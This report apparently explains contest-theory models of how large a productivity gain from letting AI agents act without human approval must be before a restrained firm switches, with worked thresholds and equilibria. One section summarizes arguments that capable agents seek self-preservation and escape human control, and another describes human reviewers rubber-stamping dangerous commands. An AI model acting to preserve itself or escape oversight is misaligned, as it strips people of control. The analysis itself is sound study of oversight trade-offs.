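# Contest models of AI autonomy: how large a productivity edge makes a restrained actor switch

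## The question and the parts of the calculation

Companies, laboratories and states now have to choose whether to require a person's approval before their AI agents do anything consequential or let the agents act alone. Approval takes time. When a rival drops the requirement and gets more work out of the same technology, an actor that keeps it may lose customers, a patent or a military lead, and if the gap in output is wide enough, keeping it is no longer worthwhile. A contest model of AI autonomy is an economic model used to calculate how wide that gap has to be. It is based on contest theory, the part of game theory that deals with rivals who spend resources to win a prize.

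### One agent, two ways of using it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", but how independently they work depends on whoever deploys them.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for programmers, has an example that illustrates the difference between supervised and autonomous use. A customer asks a shop's AI support agent to cancel order 123, and the agent has a tool for cancelling orders. In supervised use, the programmer marks that tool as needing approval. The model still works out that it should cancel the order, but the program pauses before anything happens. An employee approves or rejects the cancellation, perhaps much later, and the program resumes from where it stopped. In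 autonomous use, the same model with the same tool and request cancels the order at once, because the tool isn't marked as needing approval.

A developer can therefore choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever the model's ability. This is the main claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an approver, the agent plans and works by itself, and involves the user only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. When the user is an observer, the agent never asks for the user's input, but the user can read its logs and, in an emergency, switch it off.

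Some agents move between levels of autonomy during a day's work. The agent in *HERA* (2026), which measures quantum devices in a laboratory, writes its own measurement code in both supervised and autonomous modes. A human operator runs each piece of code in supervised mode, while the agent runs it in autonomous mode, within instrument limits that it never alters. If the agent has any concern about the device's safety, it stops and leaves the operator to run the code until the operator grants it autonomy again.

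A *restrained actor* is a firm, laboratory or state that uses AI but requires human approval for its consequential actions. *Switching*, which game theorists would call defection, means dropping that requirement and letting AI agents act alone. An actor that switches may well keep automatic safeguards like HERA's.

That person may not have been contributing much. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. The evidence to check is how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the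 testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was defending a product decision, and people may be more careful with their own systems than the testers were with code that wasn't theirs. But a firm whose reviewers approve nearly everything already has most of the risks of autonomy as well as the delays of supervision. It would lose little by switching, whereas the choice is harder for actors whose reviewers catch mistakes.

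### Why some hold back and others expect them to give way

Much of the restraint on AI autonomy has practical reasons. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams that built them limited autonomy on purpose to keep the systems controllable and reliable. Practice has changed since then. In August 2026, Anthropic made a mode without step-by-step approval the default on its individual and team plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

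Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a graver case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it reliably avoids unwanted behaviour, and that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore escape human control for good. Because the harm could extend to human extinction and its likelihood is unknown, they invoke the precautionary principle and propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain data and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. It could also check the actions that agents propose. Their proposal is stricter than an approval rule, because a restrained actor, as this report uses the term, still runs agents.

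In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that restraint is hard to keep up. They write that competition between laboratories and between countries selects for AI that is more autonomous and so more dangerous, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They do not estimate how strong the selection is.

The best-known argument that autonomous AI will win commercially comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would calculate the best action and display it for a person to carry out. Gwern's economic objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps left unchanged limit how much faster the whole process can get. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed.

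A worked calculation shows why the pressure grows as AI improves. Suppose an agent needs nine minutes for a job and its reviewer needs one. Removing the review cuts the job from ten minutes to nine, and output rises by about 11%. Now suppose that a better model does its part in one minute while the reviewer still needs one. Removing the review now doubles output. The reviewer is no slower than before, but has become half of the process. (This holds only where each job waits for its reviewer. An agent that can start on other work during the wait loses less.)

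Gwern adds that people can make the work worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the human contribution helped for years, but around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit. Gwern concedes that law, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may delay autonomous AI, "but the pressure will always be there", and says markets will prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", without specifying how much worse. Gwern also argues that systems which learn to act become more intelligent than systems which only predict, but this argument compares two differently built AIs and doesn't apply to an actor deciding how to use the one it has.

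Although their conclusions differ, both sides expect competition to push actors towards AI autonomy, and both accept that fear of bad outcomes pushes the other way. Neither quantifies how much competitive pressure would make a particular actor switch.

### The contest and the best response

*An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of Beviá and Corchón's textbook, defines a contest as a situation in which several parties compete for a prize through costly actions, such as effort or investment. Its examples include elections, lawsuits, wars, sport and patent races. The *prize* is whatever the contestants are after, such as an office, a territory, a patent or a contract. A *contest success function* is a formula that turns the contestants' efforts or outputs into chances of winning, or into shares of the prize.

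*The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) lists what a model of this kind has to specify: the contenders, the actions open to them, the prize, the contest success function and the cost of each action. In most textbook contests, the action is an amount of spending, and the problem is to find how much each side will spend. The question about autonomy is simpler if spending is held fixed, because the restrained actor then chooses only whether to keep or drop the approval requirement. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, minus its costs.

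A *best response* is the choice that leads to the best outcome for an actor, given what its rivals do. The best response to a restrained rival may therefore differ from the best response to one that has already switched. When every contestant is playing a best response to all the others, none can gain by changing course alone. Economists call this situation a Nash equilibrium. It can still be bad for everyone in it, and Bengio and colleagues call the race between AI developers a tragic game in this sense.

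### The autonomy premium and the threshold premium

The *autonomy premium*, written *a*, is the proportional gain in useful output when the same AI works autonomously instead of under supervision. Useful output excludes work that somebody has to discard or redo. If a firm's agents settle 100 customer requests a day with human approval and would settle 120 without it, the premium is 20%, or *a* = 0.2. Autonomy therefore multiplies useful output by *A* = 1 + *a*, which here is 1.2.

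The baseline for the autonomy premium is the restrained firm's output with AI, which is easy to confuse with its output before AI. Suppose that the same firm settled only 40 requests a day before it had any AI. The gain from 40 to 100 is large, but the restrained firm already has it and keeps it whatever it decides about approval. Only the gain from 100 to 120 depends on that decision. Most figures on AI and productivity, and many economic models, compare workers who have AI with workers who do not. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), for example, models firms that replace employees with AI. They automate more than is good for them collectively, because each firm bears only a fraction of the lost demand that its own layoffs cause. The model also deals with competition and restraint, but it compares AI with human labour, so it cannot be used to work out an autonomy premium.

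Anthropic reports a more relevant figure, which compares users of a single product. Among its business customers, those who use Claude Code's autonomous mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than other users. But these users chose the mode and may already have been more productive, and the count includes bad changes.

The *threshold premium*, *a**, is the smallest autonomy premium at which switching is the restrained actor's best response. The premium depends on how good the agents are and how much the reviewers slow them down, while the threshold depends on the contest. Two firms with the same 20% premium can therefore face different thresholds, and switching may be the best response for one but not the other.

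### Two firms and $600,000 a month

Suppose two firms sell the same service to the same customers and compete for business worth $600,000 a month in profit. They are equal in size, skill and spending, they use the same AI agents, and both require human approval. Each can therefore expect a profit of $300,000 a month.

One of the two firms now considers switching while the other stays restrained. Its agents would get more done, so it could expect to win more of the business, but they would also make mistakes that a reviewer would have stopped. The *error bill*, *L*, is the extra expected cost of errors that the switching actor itself bears, minus what it saves on human review. Here *L* is $30,000 a month, or 5% of the prize (*l* = 0.05). How productive must autonomy be before the firm should switch?

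The figures so far do not settle it. Five inputs decide the answer, and the two firms' situation leaves most of them open.

*Decisiveness*, written *m*, is how strongly a lead in output raises the odds of winning. At *m* = 0, output has no effect, for example if customers choose by habit or location, so no premium would earn back the $30,000. As *m* grows without limit, the best performer always wins. A 1% lead would then take the entire $600,000, and the firm would be paying $30,000 to gain another $300,000. Real markets lie between these extremes, so a premium of a few per cent may be enough in one market but not in another.

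The $600,000 prize could be a single contract that goes to one firm (a *winner-take-all prize*) or the business of many buyers, split between the firms according to performance (a *proportional prize*). In the basic theory, the same formula applies to both because a 60% chance of the whole prize has the same average value as a certain 60% share. Beviá and Corchón note that this equivalence can fail when contests run over time and a contestant can go bankrupt.

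A larger error bill raises the threshold, because switching must then win the firm more business to cover it. The bill includes only the costs that the switching firm pays. If its agents wrongly cancel an order and the customer bears the loss without complaint or compensation, that loss does not affect the firm's decision.

A *shared disaster* is a failure of one actor's AI that destroys value for all contestants. For example, one firm's agents might leak so much customer data that the regulator closes the whole market. The extreme case is the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues fear. Restraint protects an actor only from shared disasters caused by its own AI, so a restrained firm whose rival has switched is still exposed to the rival's failures, without the extra output that switching would bring.

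The remaining input is the actor's attitude to risk. Corchón's basic model assumes that contestants care only about average payoffs, but many also care about uncertainty. *Risk aversion* is a willingness to give up expected gain to avoid uncertainty, and an actor with high *risk tolerance* gives up little. Errors that cost an average of $30,000 a month may come as a single loss of $360,000 once a year. A firm with large reserves can treat these as much the same, but a firm that could not survive the single loss has reason to demand a far larger premium before it switches.

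## How a lead in output becomes a chance of winning

A contest success function turns the contestants' outputs (*x*1, *x*2 and so on) into chances of winning. Every chance must lie between 0 and 1, the chances must add up to 1, and a contestant's chance must rise with its own output and fall as its rivals' output grows. Economists usually put effort or spending into the function, but Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions* that effort can itself be the product of labour, capital and other inputs, so useful output fits just as well.

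### The ratio form

Most contest models use a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying. With two contestants, it is:

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

The exponent *m* is the contest's decisiveness. The ratio of the two contestants' chances is p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^m, so it depends only on the ratio of their outputs. If two firms start with equal output and one raises its output by a factor of *A*, its odds of winning go from even to *A*^*m* to 1. We call *A*^*m* the *odds multiplier*, *t*. With a 25% lead and *m* = 3, *t* is 1.25^3, or about 1.95, which gives the leading firm a 66.1% chance of winning.

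The table gives the chance of beating a single rival, calculated from Tullock's formula.

| Lead in output | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 72.2% |
| 25% | 55.6% | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| 100% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 99.9% |

A 10% lead in output gives a higher chance of winning a very decisive contest (*m* = 10) than twice the rival's output gives in an indecisive one (*m* = 1).

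For any number of contestants, the formula becomes:

pi = xi^m / (x1^m + x2^m + ... + xn^m)

In a market of four equal firms, each has a 25% chance of winning. If one of them gains a 25% lead over the other three and *m* = 3, its chance rises to 39.4%. It is still 1.95 times as likely to win as any single rival.

### The difference form

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) made two objections to the ratio form. First, it implies that a contestant that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other side commits, whereas a country that surrenders without a fight usually keeps something. Second, Hirshleifer thought that extra forces should help most when two armies are level, because they can then turn a slight inferiority into a slight superiority. In the ratio form, they help most when an army is somewhat behind (at about 79% of the enemy's strength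 when *m* = 3), and if *m* is 1 or less, each addition helps less than the one before.

Hirshleifer's alternative meets both objections:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 - x1)))

Here exp(*z*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. The constant *k* does the job that *m* does in the ratio form. For many contestants, the formula is:

pi = exp(k xi) / (exp(k x1) + exp(k x2) + ... + exp(k xn))

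The chance of winning depends on the proportional lead in the ratio form and on the absolute lead in the difference form. Suppose one firm's agents settle 120 customer requests a day and its rival's settle 100. With *k* = 0.04, the difference form gives the leader a 69% chance. The chance is still 69% at 1,020 requests against 1,000, because the lead is again 20 requests, but it rises above 99.9% at 1,200 against 1,000. With *m* = 3, the ratio form gives the leader a 63% chance at both 120 against 100 and 1,200 against 1,000, but only 51% at 1,020 against 1,000.

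Neither form is right everywhere. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, illustrates this with two fighters against one. The difference form gives the two fighters the same chance of winning as 1,001 against 1,000, although one extra fighter surely matters less in a large army. The ratio form gives them the same chance as 2,000 against 1,000, although a large force may make better use of a two-to-one advantage than a pair of fighters can. Hwang constructed a more general formula that has both forms as limiting cases, and reported no consensus on which of the two is better.

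Corchón has a more practical complaint, that formulas based on differences give chances that depend on the units. Counted over a five-day week, 120 and 100 requests a day become 600 and 500. With *k* still at 0.04, the leader's chance jumps from 69% to 98%, though only the units have changed. To avoid this, the modeller has to divide *k* by five.

The ratio form is exactly the difference form applied to the logarithms of the outputs, with *m* in place of *k*, because x^m equals exp(m ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Jia and colleagues also note this. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% lead is the same size whether the rival settles 100 requests or 1,000. For small leads, the difference form behaves roughly like a ratio form whose decisiveness is *k* times the rival's output. With *k* = 0.04, that decisiveness is about 4 when the rival settles 100 requests a day and about 40 when it settles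 1,000.

### Why these formulas and not others

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) discuss a common criticism of contest theory in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*. Critics say the theory's predictions rest on particular formulas that nobody has a strong reason to believe. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages think this is somewhat unfair, partly because economists have derived the formulas from simpler assumptions.

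One way is to list properties that any reasonable formula should have and work out which formulas have them all. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this with five axioms, which in terms of output are:

- The chances add up to 1, and every contestant that produces something has some chance.
- Producing more raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others'.
- Only output counts, so two contestants that swapped outputs would also swap chances.
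- If only some of the contestants compete, the outputs of the absent ones make no difference.
- In that smaller contest, the chances of those who remain keep the same proportions to one another as in the full contest.

Together, the axioms imply that each contestant's chance of winning is its "impact" divided by the sum of everyone's impacts, where impact is some increasing function of output. The formula takes the ratio form if we also assume that multiplying all outputs by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, and the difference form if we instead assume that adding the same amount to all outputs does.

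Some of the axioms are open to doubt. Corchón questions the last one using a sports league in which team 1 always does better than team 2 when they meet, but has an even chance of losing badly to team 3. Teams 1 and 2 each win the league half the time. If team 3 withdraws, team 1 wins every time, so the ratio between the two teams' chances changes. The same could happen in a market if one supplier takes customers mainly from one of its rivals. The axiom that only output counts fails when buyers favour a particular firm, perhaps because they trust its human reviewers. Modellers can allow for this by giving that firm's impact a greater weight.

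The proof also needs at least three contestants. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that counterexamples exist for two, so the axioms alone don't establish either formula for a contest between two firms.

Another derivation starts from luck. Suppose a contestant's performance is its output multiplied by a random factor, and the best performance wins. Jia and colleagues report that if the random factors are independent and follow an inverse exponential distribution, the chances of winning take exactly the ratio form. If luck is instead added to output and follows an extreme value distribution, the chances take the difference form. The choice of form therefore depends on whether luck scales with the size of the operation or stays about the same.

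This gives decisiveness a concrete meaning, because luck varies less when *m* is higher. The distribution implies that a typical swing of luck (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) multiplies or divides performance by about 3.6 at *m* = 1, about 1.5 at *m* = 3 and about 1.14 at *m* = 10. A 25% lead is therefore much smaller than a typical swing at *m* = 1 but larger than one at *m* = 10.

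For one kind of contest, theory gives the value of *m*. Jia and colleagues describe Baye and Hoppe's model of innovation, in which firms run independent trials, each trial yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the trials, which is the ratio form with *m* = 1. A laboratory whose agents ran twice as many such experiments as a rival's would have a two-in-three chance of winning. Its chance would be lower if the extra experiments were near-copies of one another.

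### When doing nothing can be an equilibrium

The formulas give the chance of winning for given outputs, but Hirshleifer's best-known result is about how much effort contestants choose when they compete for a prize worth *V*. They can choose any level of effort, including zero, and each unit costs 1. Hirshleifer asked whether "peace", in which both sides choose zero, or "submission", in which only one side does, can be a Nash equilibrium.

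With the ratio form, neither peace nor submission can be an equilibrium. If both sides choose zero effort and split the prize evenly, either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% with a tiny effort, so one would deviate whatever the prize is worth. If only one side chooses zero, the other wins everything with any positive effort, so it would always gain by making a little less. There is no smallest positive effort at which it would want to stop.

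With the difference form, a tiny effort raises the chance of winning only slightly. When the sides are level, one more unit of effort raises it by about *k*/4, which is worth *kV*/4 to a side that values the prize at *V*. In Hirshleifer's example, *k* is 0.04 and each side values the prize at 100, so the first unit would bring in 1 and cost 1. Further units bring in less, because the curve flattens once a contestant is ahead. Neither side therefore gains by making any effort, and each keeps an expected profit of 50.

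Hirshleifer's numbers are right at the limit for peace. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that peace is the equilibrium if and only if neither side values the prize at more than 4/*k*, which is 100 here. Up to that limit, zero effort is each side's best response to anything the other might do, so peace doesn't depend on trust. It would end if either side valued the prize at 101.

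One side submits when the other wants the prize much more. Hirshleifer kept *k* at 0.04 and set the prize's value at 400 for one side and 100 for the other. In equilibrium, the side that values the prize more makes an effort of about 65.8 and takes a share of 0.933, for a profit of 307.4. The other makes no effort and still gets a share of 0.067, worth 6.7. Matching its opponent's effort would raise its share to one half, worth 50, but would cost 65.8.

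Ewerhart shows that making one side's effort more effective influences its choices in the same way as making the prize more valuable to it. Suppose the prize is worth 60 to each side, well within the limit of 100. If a new technology doubles the effect of one side's effort, that side behaves as if the prize were worth 120 and begins to compete. The other side still does best with zero effort, so peace turns into submission.

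Zero effort can also be an equilibrium choice in larger contests. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one contestant is active when luck plays a large or moderate part. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) extends the analysis to contests in which luck hardly matters. In these, each contestant either stays out altogether or, at least some of the time, bids close to the second-highest of the contestants' valuations of the prize.

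If restraint means zero effort, choosing the ratio form rules out mutual restraint before the modeller adds any facts about AI, whereas the difference form leaves it possible. A conclusion that competition makes restraint hopeless might therefore come from the formula alone.

The ratio form rules out peace because of one narrow feature, the rule that zero effort wins nothing against any positive effort. Yu studies versions with a "headstart", a constant *b* added to each contestant's impact, which gives even an idle contestant some chance. A worked calculation uses the simplest version, p1 = (b + x1) / (2b + x1 + x2). When both sides start from zero, the first unit of effort is worth *V*/(4*b*), where *V* is the prize, so peace is an equilibrium whenever *V* is no more than 4*b*. With *b* = 25, peace is possible up to a prize of 100, as in Hirshleifer's example.

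### A choice between two positive outputs

A restrained actor already gets useful output from its supervised agents, so its output is above zero even if it doesn't switch. It has two options: keep that output, or switch and produce more.

In the earlier example, two firms compete for $600,000 a month, and switching carries an error bill of $30,000. If each firm's agents settle 100 requests a day under supervision and would settle 110 alone, the autonomy premium is 10%. In the ratio form with *m* = 1, a firm that switches while its rival stays restrained raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. That gain is worth about $14,300 a month, less than half of the error bill, so the firm does better to keep its approval rule. The other firm faces the same figures, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. With *m* = 3, the chance rises to 57.1%, a gain worth about $42,600 a month, so switching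 pays.

The ratio form therefore allows restraint here. Hirshleifer's argument against peace assumed that one side could go from half the prize to all of it with almost no effort. Against a rival with positive output, a 10% premium brings only a limited gain, which the losses from errors can outweigh.

The difference form can also give either answer, depending on *k*. With *k* = 0.01, the same switch is worth about $15,000 a month and the firm should stay restrained, while with *k* = 0.04 it is worth about $59,200 a month and the firm should switch. For a choice like this, the size of *m* or *k* matters more than the formula.

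The formulas diverge as AI improves. Suppose better models quadruple both firms' supervised output to 400 requests a day, while the premium stays at 10% and the prize and the error bill don't change. In the ratio form with *m* = 1, switching is still worth $14,300. In the difference form with *k* = 0.01, its value rises from $15,000 to $59,200, because the lead has grown from 10 requests to 40. A modeller who uses the difference form and holds *k* fixed will therefore predict that progress in AI weakens restraint even when the premium stays the same. The ratio form seems the better guide when customers compare suppliers with one another, and it suits a premium stated as a percentage. The difference form may be better when a surplus of fixed size decides the outcome, for instance when every drone beyond the number of a defender's interceptors gets through.

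Hirshleifer's problem arises again when requiring human approval leaves an actor with no useful output. If an agent must answer an offer within a second and its reviewer needs a minute, the supervised agent misses every offer. Two supervised firms would split the business evenly, but in the ratio form the first to switch would take all of it, whatever the value of *m*. Restraint would then be a best response only if the errors from switching cost at least $300,000 a month, half the prize.

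## The threshold when each actor pays for its own errors

In the simplest case, two equal firms compete for a fixed prize, and each pays only for its own errors. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs, and autonomy would bring both the same premium and the same error costs. Each firm then only has to compare the extra business autonomy would win with the cost of the errors it would cause.

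### From the error bill to the premium

While both firms are restrained, each has an even chance of winning. If one of them switches, its odds go from even to *t* to 1, and its chance of winning becomes *t*/(1 + *t*). Switching pays if the increase in that chance is larger than the error bill, written as a fraction of the prize:

t/(1 + t) - 1/2 > l

At the threshold, the two sides are equal. The firm's chance of winning is then 1/2 + *l*, and its rival's is 1/2 - *l*. Dividing one by the other gives the odds multiplier that the firm needs:

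t = (1 + 2l) / (1 - 2l)

In the ratio form, *t* equals *A*^*m*, so the output multiplier at the threshold is the *m*-th root of this:

A* = [(1 + 2l) / (1 - 2l)]^(1/m)

The threshold premium is *A** minus 1. In the example of the two firms competing for $600,000 a month, the error bill is $30,000, or 5% of the prize. Switching must therefore raise the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which means multiplying its odds by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. The firm needs a premium of about 22% at *m* = 1, 7% at *m* = 3 and 2% at *m* = 10.

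The table repeats the calculation for larger error bills.

| Error bill | Odds multiplier needed | Threshold at *m* = 1 | Threshold at *m* = 3 | Threshold at *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the prize | 1.22 | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% of the prize | 2.33 | 133% | 33% | 9% |
| 45% of the prize | 19 | 1,800% | 167% | 34% |

For small error bills, the threshold is roughly 4*l*/*m*. In the example at *m* = 1, this rule gives 20%, and the exact threshold is 22%. The rule underestimates the threshold for large bills, because a firm that is already ahead gains less from each further increase in output. With a bill of 20% and *m* = 1, it gives 80%, but the exact threshold is 133%.

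In the difference form, the threshold is an absolute lead. With a 5% error bill, the firm's agents must settle about five more requests a day than the rival's if *k* = 0.04, or 20 more if *k* = 0.01.

### Why no premium can cover a very large error bill

As *l* approaches one half, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the threshold grows without limit. An evenly matched firm already wins half the time, so certain victory would add only 50 percentage points to its chance of winning, which is worth $300,000 a month in the example. If errors cost the firm that much or more, it should stay restrained however productive its agents would be working alone.

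This ceiling doesn't depend on the contest success function, because an actor's chance of winning can't exceed 100%. But decisiveness matters just below the ceiling. With an error bill of 45%, an actor in a very decisive contest (*m* = 10) would switch if its agents were 34% more productive alone than under supervision. At *m* = 1, they would have to be 19 times as productive.

### When the rival has already switched

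Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a common objection from inside the AI industry that a laboratory may lose commercial leadership to a rival if it slows its research. But when two equal firms each bear the losses from their own errors, one firm's switch does not lower the productivity edge at which the other would switch.

Suppose the rival has switched and gained the same premium. The restrained firm's chance of winning has fallen to 1/(1 + *t*). If it switches too, the premiums cancel out and its chance returns to 1/2. It therefore gains 1/2 - 1/(1 + *t*), which equals *t*/(1 + *t*) - 1/2, the gain from switching first. The error bill is also the same, so the threshold is the same whether or not the rival has switched.

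The rival's switch hurts the restrained firm by the same amount whether or not the firm also switches. The next table gives one firm's expected monthly profit in the example with *m* = 3 and a premium of 10%, which is above the 7% threshold.

| | Rival restrained | Rival switched |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays restrained | $300,000 | $257,400 |
| Firm switches | $312,600 | $270,000 |

Switching earns a firm an extra $12,600 a month whatever its rival does, but the firm loses $42,600 a month if the rival switches, whether or not it switches too. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with $30,000 a month less than if both had stayed restrained, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This happens even if neither firm fears the other, and a promise by one to stay restrained would not change the other's best response. To avoid this outcome, they would need an agreement that binds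 both. With a premium of 5%, they would need no agreement, because each would do best to stay restrained whatever the other did.

The closest published model is in Berentsen's *The Economics of Doping* (2002), where two athletes decide secretly and at the same time whether to take a drug. The drug raises an athlete's chance of winning but has drawbacks for the user, which may include damage to health, the price of the drug and a dislike of cheating. Berentsen showed that doping, which earlier writers had treated as a prisoner's dilemma, is one only if the athletes have equal prospects of winning.

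Even between equal firms, the threshold stays the same only if both would gain the same premium from autonomy. If autonomy has doubled the rival's output, the restrained firm is well behind, so it needs a premium of 24.3% at *m* = 1 instead of 22.2%.

An actor's loss from its own errors must also be the same whether it wins or loses. In the AI race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company chooses each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Unsafe steps add to a private risk of a setback, but only the winner of the race faces that risk. As a worked example, suppose that autonomous errors take 10% of the prize from the winner and nothing from the loser. At *m* = 1, the threshold is then 25% against a restrained rival and 22.2% against one that has switched. The rival's switch lowers the threshold slightly because a firm facing a stronger rival wins less often,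 and so loses less often from its own errors.

### A favourite and an underdog

Now suppose one firm is larger. While both are restrained, it wins 80% of the business, or $480,000 a month, and the smaller firm wins 20%. In contest theory, the contestant more likely to win is called the favourite and its opponent the underdog. Each firm's error bill is still $30,000, and *m* is 1.

To make up for its own errors, the favourite must raise its chance of winning from 80% to 85%. This moves its odds from 4:1 to about 5.67:1, which takes a premium of 42%. The underdog must go from 20% to 25%, which takes a premium of 33%. These thresholds assume a restrained rival. If the underdog switches, the favourite's threshold falls to 33%, but if the favourite switches, the underdog's rises to 42%.

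The two numbers swap because the prize is fixed, so one firm's gain is the other's loss. If the underdog has switched, the favourite can follow and win back exactly what the underdog took, so following is worthwhile for the favourite at the same premium that made switching worthwhile for the underdog. Likewise, an underdog that follows the favourite wins back only the small amount the favourite took.

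Multiplying a contestant's odds by a given factor changes its chance of winning most when the contest is close. A favourite that is far ahead therefore gains little from switching, but it gains more once the underdog has switched, because the contest is then closer. When the favourite switches, the underdog falls further behind and gains less from the same premium.

A larger error bill widens the contrast. If the bill were $120,000 a month, or 20% of the prize, no premium would make it worthwhile for the favourite to switch first, because it has only 20% of the business left to win. Once the underdog had switched, a premium of 167% would be enough for the favourite to follow. The claim that rivals' adoption lowers the threshold therefore holds for favourites, but the threshold rises for underdogs.

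Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found a similar asymmetry in how much effort contestants make. A favourite that can commit before its rival chooses makes more effort than it otherwise would, and an underdog makes less. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, explains that this happens because extra effort becomes more valuable to the favourite, and less valuable to the underdog, when the rival works harder. Dixit's contestants can adjust their effort by any amount, while a restrained actor has a yes-or-no choice, but the thresholds move for the same reason. In the ratio form, they move this way for every premium and every value of *m* above zero.

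Dixit's prediction has some experimental support. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first committed more effort than in the equilibrium without commitment, and that underdogs often chose their best response.

Hirshleifer objected that Dixit's analysis assumes both sides make some effort in equilibrium, which the difference form doesn't guarantee. This doesn't affect thresholds calculated for fixed outputs. Kirkegaard proved the result for a wide class of two-player contests, but with a more relevant caveat, that the proof applies only where luck affects both contestants in the same way. If one product developer's results vary more than another's, for instance, the favourite may not respond as Dixit predicted. Autonomy could create such a difference if agents working alone produced more brilliant results and more failures than supervised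 ones.

#### A range with no stable outcome

If the premium is between 33% and 42%, no pair of choices is stable. Suppose it is 37% and both firms are restrained. The underdog gains by switching, and the favourite then gains by following. The underdog is then back at 20% and bears the losses from its own errors, so it gains by restoring human approval. Once it does, the favourite no longer needs autonomy and restores approval too, which returns both firms to where they started.

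Berentsen found the same kind of range between unequal athletes. The only equilibrium within that range is in "mixed strategies", in which each side switches with a probability that leaves the other side no better off with one option than the other. Applying Berentsen's formulas to the two firms gives a switching probability of 27% for the favourite and 73% for the underdog when the premium is 35%. When the premium is 40%, the probabilities are 86% and 14%.

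A higher premium makes the underdog less likely to switch because the favourite also gains more from autonomy at that premium, and it stays indifferent only if the underdog is less of a threat. Firms probably don't choose their approval rules at random, so a more practical reading is that neither can count on the other's choice, even if each knows everything about the other's costs and productivity.

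In Berentsen's model, the opportunity to dope never leaves either athlete better off in equilibrium. For some parameter values, the favourite is more likely than the underdog to take the drug but less likely to win than if there were no drug.

#### When the larger firm makes more errors

Assuming equal error bills may favor the larger firm. At *m* = 1, it has four times the smaller firm's output, so its agents could well make four times as many errors. If errors cost the larger firm $48,000 a month and the smaller firm $12,000, the smaller firm's threshold is 13% against a restrained rival and 14% against one that has switched. The larger firm's thresholds are 83% and 56%.

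At premiums from about 13% to 56%, the smaller firm switches and the larger one stays restrained. This outcome is stable because the smaller firm gains more from switching than its errors cost, while the larger one loses too little business to justify following. The smaller firm's switch considerably lowers the premium at which the larger firm would switch, but not by enough to change its decision.

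### Three equal actors

With three equal firms, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the prize is still $600,000, the error bill is $30,000 and *m* is 1, a firm needs a premium of 24.3% to switch while both rivals are restrained. The threshold rises to 25.3% when one rival has switched and 26.5% when both have.

Each of the three firms is an underdog against its two rivals combined. When a rival switches, the firm's chance of winning falls further below one half, so switching brings it less business. Dixit also found that in contests with many players, a player will commit too much effort if none of its rivals has a better than even chance. This fits the same pattern, because contestants with a less than even chance cut back when another does more, which rewards the one that commits first.

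Since the threshold rises with each switch, firms identical in skill, costs and caution can end up with different policies. At a premium of 25%, one firm switches and the other two stay restrained. At 26%, two switch. In this example, each split occurs only within a narrow range of premiums.

Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, found similar patterns among three or more equally good athletes. They assumed that an athlete who takes the drug always beats one who doesn't. If prize money falls by the same amount from each rank to the next, either everyone dopes or nobody does, apart from a borderline case. Other prize structures can lead some athletes to dope while equally good rivals stay clean.

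A calculation using their assumptions shows how this happens when three athletes compete for a single prize. The first athlete to dope raises their chance of winning from one third to 1, a gain of two thirds. The second goes from no chance to one half, and the third from no chance to one third. If the expected penalty for doping equals 40% of the prize's value, two athletes dope and the third does not.

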